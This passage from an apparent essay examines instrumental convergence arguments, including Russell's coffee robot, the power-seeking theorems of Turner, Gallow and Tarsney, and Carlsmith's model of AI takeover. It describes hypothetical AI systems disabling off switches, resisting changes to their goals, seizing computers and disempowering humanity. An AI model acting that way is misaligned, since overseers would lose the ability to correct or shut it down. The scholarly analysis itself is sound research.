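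LeCun also claimed in the thread, and this does bear on the inference, that instrumental goals are much weaker drives than built-in ones, or else solitary animals such as orangutans would dominate each other. In the first case the robot's reason to disable the switch is indeed weak, worth only 0.02 when the coffee is worth 1, but a weak reason is enough if nothing opposes it. The orangutan example is weak evidence, because an animal that lives mostly alone has little to gain from ruling others, so even a strong tendency to pursue useful power would seldom show.

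Intelligence affects this calculation mainly through $r$. A more intelligent robot is better at disabling switches and avoiding retaliation, but its designers set the values of $V$ and $c$. The example therefore does not refute the narrow claim that intelligence by itself does not produce a will to dominate. Premise 6, that nothing seeks power unless it has such a will, is false for this robot, which disables its switch even though it values only coffee. Disabling the switch does not give the robot control over anyone, however, and getting from useful power to domination takes several more steps.

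### After the coffee arrives

LeCun's first answer points to a real difference between wanting power as a means and wanting it for itself. Suppose a second robot also places a value $d$ on being beyond anyone's control. Because it gains $d$ by disabling the switch, it does this whenever $rV + c < pV + d$.

Once the coffee is on the table, neither robot can gain anything more from fetching it, so $V$ is effectively zero. The first robot would then disable a working switch only if $c$ were less than zero, so even a tiny penalty stops it. The second would do it whenever $c$ is less than $d$. With a penalty of 0.05 and a value of 0.1 on being beyond control, its net gain is 0.05. If their owner promised never to touch the switch during a delivery, the first robot would lose its only reason to disable it, but the second would still gain from disabling it.

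Hobbes's kings behave partly like the first robot, since they turn to pleasure or admiration once their power is secure. But Hobbes thought that human desire never ends, because people want to make sure they can satisfy their future desires as well as their present ones. Some machines would also have goals that never end. A robot told to keep an office supplied with coffee, for example, would never reach a point where it could stop caring about the switch. It might seek power for as long as a robot that wanted power for its own sake, so an observer could not tell the two apart just by waiting to see whether they stopped.

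Giving an AI a finite task may not remove its incentive to acquire resources either. In a footnote, Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check the count repeatedly, and it would never stop if there were no penalty for checking. Suppose the coffee robot is 99.9 percent sure that it delivered the right cup, and another check would make it 99.99 percent sure. If a correct delivery is worth 1, the check is worth 0.0009, so a penalty of 0.001 for continuing to run would make the robot stop. LeCun's first answer therefore works for finite tasks if the designers slightly penalize continued activity.

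An AI that loses interest in power also may not give it back. If the first robot disabled its switch on the way to the kitchen, it has no reason afterwards to repair the switch or to stop its owner from repairing it. The same goes for any money or computer access it acquired, unless its objective includes returning them.

Good behaviour can also be a means to an end. Bostrom describes an agent that wants to calculate the digits of pi and cooperates with people because this gets more digits calculated. He warns that if its situation changed so that it expected more digits from destroying humanity, its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn". Designers can remove a robot's instrumental reason to seek power by changing its circumstances, but a change in circumstances can just as easily remove its reason to cooperate.

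## What the power-seeking theorems prove

Russell's coffee robot is one example of a machine whose goal gives it a reason to disable its off switch. Omohundro and Bostrom make a claim about goals in general, and checking it requires deciding which goals to count and how to measure power. Several researchers have tried to check the claim mathematically, but they reach different results, largely because they count goals differently.

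### A vote among goals

The best-known theorem comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They wanted to clarify the dispute with sceptics such as LeCun and Zador, whom they cite as arguing that people fear power-seeking machines because they imagine machines as human.

Turner and colleagues work with Markov decision processes, the kind of model Russell used for the coffee robot. A *state* is a situation the agent can be in. A *reward function* represents the agent's goal by giving every state a number. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state. An *optimal* policy collects as much reward as possible, and Turner and colleagues use it to represent a highly intelligent agent.

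They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure how much of it a state offers:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\big[\,V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\,\big]$$

- $s$ is the state the agent is in.
- $\gamma$ is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives one step later counts $\gamma$ times as much, so an agent with a rate near 1 is patient.
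- $R$ is a reward function, and $R(s)$ is the reward it gives to the present state.
- $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy would collect from this state onwards. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent can no longer affect where it is now.
- $\mathbb{E}_R$ takes the average over a chosen collection of reward functions, so a state scores well only if it is useful for many goals.
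- $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ turns the total into a figure per step. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, staying forever in a state that pays 1 is worth 10, or 9 without the first step, and 9 × 0.1/0.9 is 1.

Suppose a cleaning robot stands at a fork. If it turns left, it shuts down for good. If it turns right, it enters a hall, from which it can go to the kitchen, the study or the porch and stay there. Each of these four outcomes has a random reward between 0 and 1. The reward for shutdown is 0.5 on average. A robot in the hall can pick the best of three rewards, which is 0.75 on average. By the formula, the hall has a power of 0.75 and shutdown has a power of 0.5.

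There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four places, and each is a possible goal for the robot. Shutdown has the highest reward in six of them, and one of the rooms has it in the other eighteen. If the robot cares only about where it ends up, it turns right and avoids shutdown under three quarters of these goals.

This is what Turner and colleagues mean by "most reward functions". They take any reward function, list all the ways of rearranging its rewards among the states, and count the arrangements in which each state is best. To prove that shutdown can't be best in a majority of them, they take any arrangement in which it is best and swap its reward with the kitchen's, which makes the kitchen best. Every arrangement in which shutdown is best therefore has a matching one in which the kitchen is best. The study and the porch add further arrangements in which shutdown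 isn't best.

One version of the theorem covers every discount rate, but it requires a symmetry that few environments have. Another covers agents that maximise their average reward over the long run, and it applies much more widely. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player who runs into a ghost enters a single "game over" state, while a player who stays alive can reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them are nothing like the game's own scoring. Keeping options open can also be harmless. In a room with a vase, the theorem suggests that optimal agents tend not to break the vase straight away, because they can't undo the break.

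Turner and colleagues give a counterexample to the claim that optimal agents must seek power by definition. One junction leads to three destinations, and another leads to two of those three. The first junction has more power, 3/4 against 2/3. But with random rewards, going to the second junction is best in two cases out of three, because the first is a detour unless the agent wants the destination that the second doesn't lead to.

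The formula also counts options the agent doesn't know how to use. Some choice of ticket would win next week's lottery, but we wouldn't say that a person buying a ticket has the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore add a version that counts only what the agent knows how to do. Suppose there are five possible final states with random rewards between 0 and 1. An agent that knows nothing and moves at random has a power of 1/2. Learning how to reach three of the states raises its power to 3/4, and learning how to reach all five raises it to 5/6, without any change in its goal.

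Turner and colleagues say their results do not prove that superintelligent machines will seek power. The theorems cover agents that behave optimally in finite environments they can fully observe, and trained systems rarely behave optimally. It is a conjecture that such agents would also pile up resources at the expense of others. Most later theorems build on the same model, so a flaw in its way of counting goals would affect them too.

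### Dreamland

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses a thought experiment to challenge the counting. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Nothing happens there except harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep.

If we add 96 dream states behind the robot's left turn, alongside the original shutdown state, the robot can end up in 100 states, and 97 of them are on the left. By the same method of counting, turning left is best for 97 of every 100 goals.

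Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two bad options. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland and stay there, but then engineers could easily remove the danger by building a Dreamland and teaching their machines about it. Or they can answer that an intelligent agent would see that the dream states are all much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to this answer, but he points out that it gives up the argument from counting states. If 97 dream states are worth no more than one shutdown state, then shutdown being a single state was never a good reason to expect agents to avoid it.

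The arithmetic supports him. If the robot must give all 97 states on the left the same reward, the left turn is best in only one case out of four, as before. So the share of goals that favour the left turn is either 97 percent or 25 percent, depending on whether two ways of counting sheep are treated as different outcomes. If the robot also doesn't care which room on the right it is in, only two outcomes remain, and each turn is best for half of the goals.

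A defender can reply that the difference between a kitchen and a porch matters to the goals people give cleaning robots, because one floor may be dirty when the other is clean. Nobody gives a robot a goal that depends on how many sheep it has counted. This seems right, and it explains why a real cleaning robot would not choose Dreamland. But the reply relies on knowing something about the robot's goal, and the theorem was supposed to work without that knowledge.

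### Rearranged goals and real agents

Thorstad's second objection is that an agent acts on the goal it has, not on rearrangements of that goal. A robot that values shutdown most will shut down, even if 18 of the 24 rearrangements of its goal would have kept it running. That count matters only if the robot could easily have ended up with one of those other goals.

Thorstad doubts that this is generally so. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two values gives a person who likes robbing old ladies and hates helping them, but it isn't plausible that he could easily have become that person. If he could also blackmail or murder her, there would be four options and 24 ways to rearrange their values, 18 of which put a crime first. That is the same majority as in the robot's case, yet the added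 options make him no more likely to commit a crime.

Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They note that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but argue that designers may still find it hard to specify one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

This is the best reply, but it moves the argument from counting to what mistakes designers make, and rearrangement is a poor model of those mistakes. Someone who tries to build a helpful robot and slightly misses will probably get one that helps too slowly or helps the wrong person, and will hardly ever get one that reverses every preference. But some small mistakes are enough to cause trouble. Russell's robot has a reason to disable its off switch because somebody asked for coffee and left out "unless I tell you to stop", an omission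 that doesn't rearrange any rewards.

Thorstad adds that training and moral learning could be far from perfect and still lead a superintelligent agent to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. If Pinker's premise 2 is right, the agent would act on that conclusion only if it also cared about it. So this part of the objection depends on what training makes an agent want.

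### Random desires

Gallow counts goals differently in *Instrumental Divergence*. He imagines that his superintelligent agent, Sia, gets her desires at random, and asks which choices become more likely as a result. He defines a desire over *worlds*, meaning complete ways that history could go, including what Sia herself does. Her desires are random if they meet three conditions:

- Nobody has reason to expect her to like one world more than another.
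- Her liking for a world is as likely to be a given amount above the average as the same amount below it.
- Learning how much she likes some worlds gives no information about how much she likes any others.

Gallow then says that Sia has a *bias* towards an option if she has a better than 1/*N* chance of choosing it from *N* options. She can have a bias towards an option and still be very unlikely to choose it, just as people who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to pick either.

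His first result is that, between any two options in a one-off decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. So if she could only seize a power station or leave it alone, she would be as likely to seize it as not. He finds three biases that appear when she has more options, or when one choice leads to another.

The first bias is towards options that leave less to chance. Suppose Sia can have one of two sure things, or toss a coin between two further outcomes, and how much she likes each outcome is drawn at random from the same bell curve. Each sure thing is her favourite option about 35 percent of the time, and the coin toss only about 30 percent. This is because the value of the toss is the average of how much she likes its two outcomes, and an average is less often extreme than a single value. For the same reason, the toss is also less often the worst option.

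Sia is also biased towards choices that lead to more choices. Suppose somebody offers her a different prize on each of five days, and the game ends when she takes one. If her favourite is equally likely to be any of the five, she has a one in five chance of taking the first prize and a four in five chance of waiting. Gallow shows that this bias appears whether Sia makes a plan at the start and sticks to it or predicts at each step what she will want to do later.

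The third bias is towards keeping her desires. Suppose Sia can either keep her present desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new ones that guarantee she will choose *a*. If she keeps her desires, she gets whichever of two outcomes she prefers, and if she changes them, she gets a third. If each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be her favourite, the probability that she keeps her desires is two-thirds. This matches Bostrom's view of goal preservation, at least in simple decisions, provided that she judges the future by her present desires.

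Gallow finds no bias towards anything else on Bostrom's list: survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or more resources. He thinks Sia might even leave more to chance by enhancing her own mind, because she can't tell in advance what she would do afterwards.

Gallow gives an example in which a preference for more choices does not lead to a preference for survival. Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of death. If she survives roulette, she gets the same choice again. Most of the possible plans begin with roulette, because the safe option leads to no further decisions. If she is equally likely to adopt any plan, she will probably choose roulette.

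He is equally cautious about whether Sia would get rid of people. People might threaten her future choices, but they also create choices, so a world without them might offer her fewer. A plan to eliminate them would also leave a lot to chance, because she would have to predict how they would fight back.

### Similar outcomes and sets of plans

Gallow posted an earlier version, *Instrumental Convergence?*, on a web forum to get feedback. Two of the objections he received challenge the basis of his method.

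Several commenters rejected Gallow's condition that how much Sia likes one world is independent of how much she likes the others. They said that similar worlds share features, so an agent that likes one will probably like the other. If Sia loves a world with a million paperclips, for example, she is unlikely to be indifferent to a world with one paperclip fewer. Gallow kept the condition in *Instrumental Divergence*.

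Another commenter objected that none of the draft's decisions included an action like improving technology, and suggested a decision with a million steps, in which Sia could improve her technology early and benefit later. Gallow answered that he had set out to prove results about every decision, not about a particular one. He agreed that when an early action opens up more plans, their number counts in its favour. But he said that such plans may also leave more to chance, which counts against them, and that he had no idea which effect would be stronger in the commenter's example.

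The commenter then objected that Gallow compares single plans when he should compare sets of plans. Suppose Sia can edit the world a million times. In one plan she makes a million small edits. In another she first improves her technology and then makes 999,999 larger edits. Gallow proves that she is equally likely to prefer either plan. But nearly all the plans that are best for some desire could still begin with improving her technology. Similarly, any two lottery tickets have the same chance of winning, but if one shop sold 90 percent of the tickets, the winning ticket probably came from that shop.

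The commenter added that neither of Gallow's two effects would matter if the world were fully predictable and Sia had the same number of actions with or without the better technology.

The objections about similar worlds and about sets of plans are connected, as a simple example shows. Suppose an agent has ten moves in which to set a dial. It can turn the dial by hand, one notch per move, or spend its first move fitting a gear, after which each move turns the dial exactly ten notches. Either way, it may skip moves. By hand it can reach all 21 positions from −10 to 10. With the gear it can reach 19 positions, the multiples of ten from −90 to 90. Three positions, −10, 0 and 10, can be reached both ways.

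| How the agent values positions | Gear is better | Hand is better | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate random score for each of the 37 reachable positions | 16 | 18 | 3 |
| A random target from −90 to 90, and the closer the better | 150 | 18 | 13 |

The first row shows the number of positions for which each method would be better if that position had the highest score. The gear has no advantage, because it gives the agent no more positions to choose from. In the second row, the agent likes positions near its target almost as much as the target itself, and the gear is better for 150 of the 181 targets. So better technology may look useless for most goals because the model leaves out that being close to a goal is usually better than being far from it.

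Real goals may not resemble the second row. A "most goals" claim always depends on the chosen distribution over goals. If most targets lay within ten notches of zero, for example, the gear would lose. One commenter thought this dependence was decisive against all arguments for instrumental convergence. In the commenter's view, the only distribution over goals that isn't arbitrary is the one that training actual AI systems produces.

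Gallow replied to a similar complaint by asking which distribution he should have used instead. He had chosen the most natural one he could think of, to be charitable to Bostrom. The question is fair, and his critics' examples show that the results depend heavily on the choice of distribution. Even so, his failure to find a bias towards resources is weak evidence against one, because he assumes that an agent's desires about similar worlds are unrelated, which removes much of what makes resources useful.

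### Ranking options by power

Tarsney tries to assume as little as possible about goals. In his model, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. From any point in the tree, the agent can achieve a set of *lotteries*, which are ways of spreading probability over the outcomes. He says an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

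He then imagines an agent with a random goal. He assumes only that no outcome is special in advance, that no pattern of preferences is ruled out, and that the agent almost certainly cares about some outcomes more than others. Its attitudes to different outcomes don't have to be independent. Power is *weakly* convergent if such an agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful of two positions as the less powerful one. Power is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent is practically certain to.

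The strength of the result depends on what makes one set of lotteries wider than another:

| The more powerful position offers | Convergence |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and some more | Strict |
| A set that extends beyond the other's in every direction | Absolute |
| The same as the first row, after swapping the labels of some outcomes | Weak |
| The same as the second row, after swapping the labels of some outcomes | Strict |

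The second row is the most important. Suppose a charity can influence which of three laws a parliament passes. It can give any one law a 50 percent chance and leave the others with 25 percent each. With more money, it could give its chosen law 60 percent and leave the others with 20 percent each. The extra money helps the charity whichever law it likes best, unless it doesn't care which one passes.

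Such an agent will also take risks for power. If the charity values its favourite law at 1 and the others at 0, its expected value is 0.5 without the money and 0.6 with it. To get the money, it would therefore accept a risk of almost one in six of ending up with nothing, since 5/6 × 0.6 = 0.5.

This result avoids Thorstad's objection about rearranged goals because it doesn't count goals. More power of this kind is better for the agent whatever its goal, so it doesn't matter which goals it might easily have had. The result also avoids the problem of choosing a distribution. The results in the last two rows of the table do not, because swapping labels treats all outcomes as interchangeable, however similar or different they are.

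Gallow objected that a definition can make the usefulness of power trivial. If power is the ability to pursue your ends at no cost, then it is worth having, but in that sense so are free birthday candles. Tarsney grants that his first two results are elementary, but he argues that they support several of Bostrom's examples. An agent that survives can usually choose to do nothing, which gives it roughly the same lottery over outcomes as being destroyed. It can also do other things, so survival gives it at least as much power. Free information can't reduce its options either, because it can always ignore what it learns. The case for resources needs more idealisation, since money doesn't help with every end.

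The trade-off for this generality is that the first two rows rarely apply to real choices, because most actions open some possibilities and close others. A person who takes a powerful job gives up a quiet life, and neither option offers everything the other does.

Tarsney proves that no ranking covering every pair of options can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose four friends each suggest a film, and Anna can have one of two powers. A veto removes one film and gives the other three a 1/3 chance each. A boost gives one film a 1/2 chance and the other three a 1/6 chance each.

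If Anna hates one film and likes the other three equally, the veto guarantees her a film she likes, while the boost leaves a 1/6 chance of the one she hates. If she likes only one film, the boost gives her a 1/2 chance of seeing it, and the veto only 1/3. So neither power is greater in general. To predict which she will choose, we have to know whether she is easy or hard to please. The same may be true of an AI system that has to choose between preventing a few disasters and securing a few excellent results.

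Prediction becomes easier near *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any goal, since Anna would no longer have to choose between a veto and a boost. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that his results are most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining that much control. They are much less informative about AI systems in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything like absolute power and pursuing it is risky and takes a lot of resources.

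He also notes that his agents care only about outcomes. An agent might instead dislike the act of seeking power, as it would with LeCun's safeguard terms. If that dislike could be arbitrarily strong, no result could be certain. Tarsney suggests that somebody who knew nothing about the agent would have to think an attraction to power as likely as an aversion, so the weaker results might still hold. But engineers who add safeguards do know something about the agent, and they can make the aversion far more likely.

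### The goal each theorem assumes

All three papers assume that agents have goals before proving anything about them. In Turner and colleagues' model, if every state has the same reward, every policy is optimal, and the robot at the fork has no reason to turn right. Gallow grants that Sia has desires, and says that if she liked all worlds equally, every act would be equally rational. Tarsney gives agents with no preferences a probability of zero, because he thinks they hardly count as agents.

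None of the theorems contradicts Pinker and LeCun's narrow claim that intelligence by itself does not produce a will to dominate. The agents in the theorems reason perfectly or almost perfectly, but their goals come from the reward function or the random draw.

Premise 6, that nothing seeks power unless it has a will to dominate, would be harder to defend. The robot's 24 goals are different ways of valuing a kitchen, a study, a porch and shutdown. None includes wanting control over anyone, but eighteen give the robot a reason to keep itself running.

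## The steps from useful power to domination

To get from useful power to domination, critics of Pinker and LeCun have to show that AI systems would go out and acquire power, and would acquire so much that people lost control of their future. Thorstad separates three claims that writers on the subject often treat as one:

1. Power would help agents with a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of agents are likely to pursue power.
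3. A wide range of agents are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

Each claim is stronger than the one before, and only the third is about domination. In defining instrumental convergence, Bostrom states the first claim and says that it implies the second. Several later writers define the idea by the first claim alone.

### From useful to pursued

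Gallow points out that being a billionaire might help him get what he wants, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money and he might well fail. Thorstad says he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it. The money would serve many of his goals, but he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

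An agent can find power useful and still not pursue it, either because the drawbacks of getting it outweigh the benefits or because the agent cares more about something else. Gallow thinks the word "incentivised" makes this easy to miss. Someone who says that an AI will be incentivised to gain power may mean that power would be useful to the AI if it had it, which is fairly easy to show, or that it would be rational for the AI to pursue power, which is much harder to show.

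The third claim needs a further argument because it is about how much power an agent will pursue. Thorstad points out that he, like most people, hopes for a salary every month, but far fewer people would rob a bank, and hardly anybody tries to rule the world. One reason is that people expect to fail, but he adds that most also find the prospect unappealing.

Some people have suggested to Gallow that gaining power would have smaller downsides for a superintelligence than for humans, so it would pursue more of it. He replies that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the downsides will be small is already assuming something about the agent's desires. This is only partly right. If a more intelligent theorem prover can obtain computer time with one hour's work instead of a hundred, it gives up fewer theorems, and we can see this knowing only that it wants to prove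 theorems. But if an agent objects to stealing, more intelligence doesn't make a robbery less objectionable to it, so we do need to know about that desire to judge the downsides.

### Deadlines and ceilings

Suppose an AI system translates one book a day. It could spend ten days obtaining a second computer, and from then on it would translate two books a day. Whether this is worth doing depends on the task:

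| Task | Books if it starts at once | Books if it gets the computer first |
|---|---|---|
| As many books as possible in 15 days | 15 | 10 |
| As many books as possible in 30 days | 30 | 40 |
| These 30 books within 30 days | 30 | 30 |
| As many books as possible in 1,000 days | 1,000 | 1,980 |

The second computer is useful in the sense of the first claim, since the system would work faster if it already had it. But with 15 days left, getting it would take more time than it saves. In general, if the preparation takes $d$ days and makes the work $k$ times faster, it saves time only when more than $kd/(k-1)$ days remain. Here that threshold is 20 days. The threshold is always larger than $d$, so a system that needed five years to take over the world's computers would have no use for them in a task due next month, even if they made the work a million times faster.

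Gallow's example is an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to hoard resources would only delay the milk. In a 2025 essay on when AI systems would seek power, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a system with ten minutes to finish a coding task. Extra computers might help, but the system might not have time to hack into them.

Carlsmith thinks many tasks people want from AI are too short to give it much reason to acquire power on a large scale. He sees no strong commercial argument for building systems that care about the unlimited future. But some useful tasks take years, such as helping a company grow or managing a retirement portfolio. A faster system also needs less time to acquire power, so a deadline that leaves today's systems too little time may leave later ones enough.

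Like the theorem prover with ten theorems to prove, the system in the table's third task has little use for more speed once it can finish the 30 books on time.

With no deadline and no ceiling on how much output it values, the system would accept very large risks. Suppose an attempt to seize computers would make it 1,000 times faster if it succeeded and get it permanently switched off if it failed. In the long run, the system would try even with a 99 percent chance of failure, because its expected output would be 0.01 × 1,000, or 10 times its present level. People rarely gamble like this with money, partly because a second billion is worth less to them than the first. If the system valued output only up to five times its present level, the same gamble would be worth 0.01 × 5, or 0.05, compared with 1 for continuing to translate, so it would continue.

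### What it is to promote a goal

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that the problem arises at an earlier step, the claim that power helps an agent achieve its goals. Bostrom's argument requires that acquiring extreme levels of resources would *promote* almost any goal. Sharadin considers the two main accounts of what it means to promote a goal.

On the first account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this requires an alternative to compare it with. Comparing it with doing nothing gives the wrong result for Artie, who has applied for a job at Princeton and will get it as long as he does nothing. Doing nothing obviously promotes his goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. Sharadin proposes that an action promotes a goal only *rather than* some other action. Artie's doing nothing, rather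 than pestering the department, promotes his getting the job.

Sharadin then argues that Bostrom's claim is either harmless or false. For almost any goal, acquiring extreme resources makes success more likely than acquiring none. This would be dangerous only if a machine had to choose between those two options, and we could prevent that by giving every machine a modest income. He compares it to the alarming-sounding claim that a man named Brett has a reason to cook and eat people rather than eat poison, when Brett also has other things to eat.

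A preference for extreme resources over *moderate* ones would be dangerous, but many goals give no reason for it. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to remain middle class is better off without the million.

On the second account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the world more like the world the goal describes. Counting a grain of sand promotes the goal of counting every grain on a beach, but gaining another dollar doesn't promote the goal of buying gum, because it doesn't make the world any more like one in which somebody has bought gum. On this account, acquiring resources promotes a goal only if the goal involves having them.

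People who believe in instrumental convergence lose little by rejecting the second account. Taken strictly, it implies that buying a saw doesn't promote building a table, since a world with the saw is no more like a world with the table than a world without the saw is. Its supporters usually allow that raising the chance of success also counts as promoting a goal, which brings back the first account.

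The first account is more plausible, but it doesn't stop a machine from choosing to take an extreme amount of resources. A machine that carries out its highest-scoring action compares that action with every alternative, including taking a modest amount. If the extreme option scores highest, the machine has a reason to choose it over the others. Whether it scores highest depends on the machine's goals.

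Sharadin has two answers about open-ended goals, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible. The first is that Bostrom has not shown that most possible goals are open-ended. The second is that pursuing extreme resources may not help even when having them would, because the pursuit is harder and can fail more disastrously. The translation system illustrates the second answer only if the risk is very high. If the attempt had a 99.95 percent chance of failure, it would be worth 0.0005 × 1,000, or 0.5, and the system would leave the computers alone.

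His first answer is a good objection to the claim that nearly every goal makes domination attractive. But Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the goals future systems actually have are what matter in the end. "Make as much money as possible" may be unusual among all possible goals but still popular with businesses.

### Competing goals and two ways to fail

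An agent with several goals may turn down a plan that would be excellent for one of them. Carlsmith admits that he left instrumental convergence "too amorphous" in some of his earlier work. He now says that it isn't enough to find some incentive to seek power, because an agent weighs its options as a whole. He names the factors that decide the matter, and a simple way to combine them is to say that the agent makes a bid for power when

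$$p\,(A - I) - (1-p)\,F > S$$

- $p$ is the chance that the bid succeeds.
- $A$ is *ambition*, or how much the agent values the power it would gain.
- $I$ is *inhibition*, or how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way.
- $F$ is *failure aversion*, or how much it dislikes trying and failing.
- $S$ is *satisfaction*, or how good its best alternative is.

Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but would then have to live on the run. Suppose she values that life at 60, minus 30 for her scruples about lying and stealing, and values getting caught at −30 and her present job at 10. Stealing is then worth 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 30, or 0, so she stays at work. Neither her scruples nor the risk would be enough to stop her alone. Stealing would be worth 30 if she were certain to succeed, and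 15 if the odds were even but she had no scruples, and both are more than her job is worth to her.

Thorstad uses the idea of competing goals to describe how badly an AI's goals would have to go wrong to threaten humanity. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would have a faulty goal but pose no such threat. He suggests two faults that would be serious enough. In *catastrophic underweighting*, the agent counts the disempowerment of humanity as much less bad than it should. In *rapid swamping*, the agent values some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of success at it outweighs humanity's disempowerment.

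Suppose the translation system counts each book as 1 and could translate 1,000 extra books a day by seizing the world's computers, which would disempower humanity. If it counts disempowering humanity as −10, it underweights the harm, and the extra books make up the loss on the first day. If it counts the harm as −1,000,000, the extra books make up the loss after 1,000 days, or less than three years, and then swamp it. A one-year deadline would prevent the swamping but not the underweighting.

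A rule works differently from a penalty. If the system rejects every plan that harms people, no number of books can outweigh the harm. The three kinds of task then compare as follows:

| Task | Would more power help? | Would the system pursue it? | Would it disempower humanity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate these 30 books within 30 days | Hardly | No, if it can already finish on time | No |
| Translate as many books as possible, with no end date | Yes | Yes, if the expected gain exceeds the cost | Yes, if it could and nothing outweighed the gain |
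| The same, with a rule against harming people | Yes | Yes, by means the rule allows | Only if some way of doing so doesn't count as harm |

The last entry depends on what the rule covers. Bales and his co-authors note that people might voluntarily hand power to AI systems because the systems are useful, as when an army lets AI control its drones. A system could gain a great deal of control this way without injuring anyone, so the rule would forbid this only if it treated people's loss of control as a harm.

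The system might also turn the rule into a goal. Carlsmith warns that a system trained to be harmless might end up trying to minimise harm, including harm in the distant future. It would then have a reason to control anyone who might cause harm, whereas a system that merely refrains from hurting people has no such reason.

### Carlsmith's case for the third step

Carlsmith gave a leading version of the argument that AI will come to dominate people in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He argues that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand their situation, and outperform people at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion. He also argues that people will have strong incentives to build them, and that building systems that behave as intended will be much harder than building ones that don't but still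 look attractive to use. In his argument, some of the faulty systems will seek power over people, and the problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power. Carlsmith regards this as a catastrophe, and Bales et al. report that he put its probability by 2070 at more than 10 percent.

He calls unintended behaviour *misaligned* if it comes from a system's objectives rather than a lack of skill. An AI that misjudges a share price while trying to make money is merely incompetent, whereas a misaligned one is more like an employee who steals from the company.

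Instrumental convergence supports this argument in two ways. If power is useful for most goals, designers will struggle to find a useful goal that gives a system no reason to seek it. Systems with very different faults may also make similar plans to gain power.

Developers could try to avoid the problem by building several limited tools instead of one planner. Carlsmith considers a company that replaces its chief executive with a group of systems: one suggests plans, another predicts earnings and a third predicts whether human judges would approve. The combined system tries to increase earnings within the law, even though none of its parts has to. This design lets people take over some of the steps as a check, but Carlsmith expects pressure to remove those people as the machines get faster.

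The argument is strongest when a machine could take over the world easily and in many different ways. In the formula, $p$ is then close to 1, so failure aversion hardly matters. Inhibition matters less too, because the machine can look for a route that its inhibitions don't rule out. The machine therefore tries to take over whenever $A$ is greater than $S$, so ruling the world only has to be somewhat more useful to it than its best alternative. Carlsmith finds it "worryingly plausible" that a superintelligent system could have this much power, but he thinks people may well be able to prevent it. He considers the argument much less clear when success is less certain.

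Thorstad doubts that the faults in AI systems' goals will be serious enough. He discusses Russell's example of a machine that tries to cure cancer quickly by giving everyone tumours to experiment on. He told the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with this one aim, and asked whether it would do this. GPT-4o answered that it would not, because its goal would be to end suffering, not create it.

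This is good evidence that the model recognised what was wrong with the plan. But if premise 2 is right, it is weaker evidence about what a system would do while actually looking for a cure.

### How much power is enough?

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne count instrumental convergence among the reasons to fear that extremely powerful AI systems would destroy humanity. They use "destroy" broadly enough to include people losing control of their own destiny. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, objects that instrumental convergence doesn't specify how much power an agent will seek. He needs some resources to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that more power is always in his interest.

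Svarc accepts that more capable agents may use more resources, but he suggests that they may also have more varied goals, including deferring to people or avoiding violent conflict. An argument that AI would destroy humanity would have to show that, for many plausible goals, pursuing power is a system's best chance of fully achieving them, even if this destroys humanity. He thinks Cappelen and his co-authors have not defended this claim. He compares AI systems with nation states, which plan ahead, favour some people over others and come into conflict, though those facts alone don't show that states will wipe everyone out.

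Cappelen and colleagues are sympathetic to the point about degree. They say they never claimed to prove that AI would destroy humanity, and that instrumental convergence needs only to lower the chance of a good outcome by a few percentage points. They also give two reasons the comparison with states may be too comforting. States deter each other because each can do the other serious damage, but people may be unable to threaten a much more powerful machine. Cappelen and colleagues are also considering a period of thousands of years, during which states might also cause a catastrophe.

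They add that people may treat AI systems badly by constantly destroying and replacing them, taking what they produce and frustrating most of their goals. In Carlsmith's terms, this lowers $S$, so a system would need less ambition to try to take power. Sharadin's modest income for machines would have the opposite effect. Neither change affects how intelligent the system is or what it ultimately wants.

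### One exception among many

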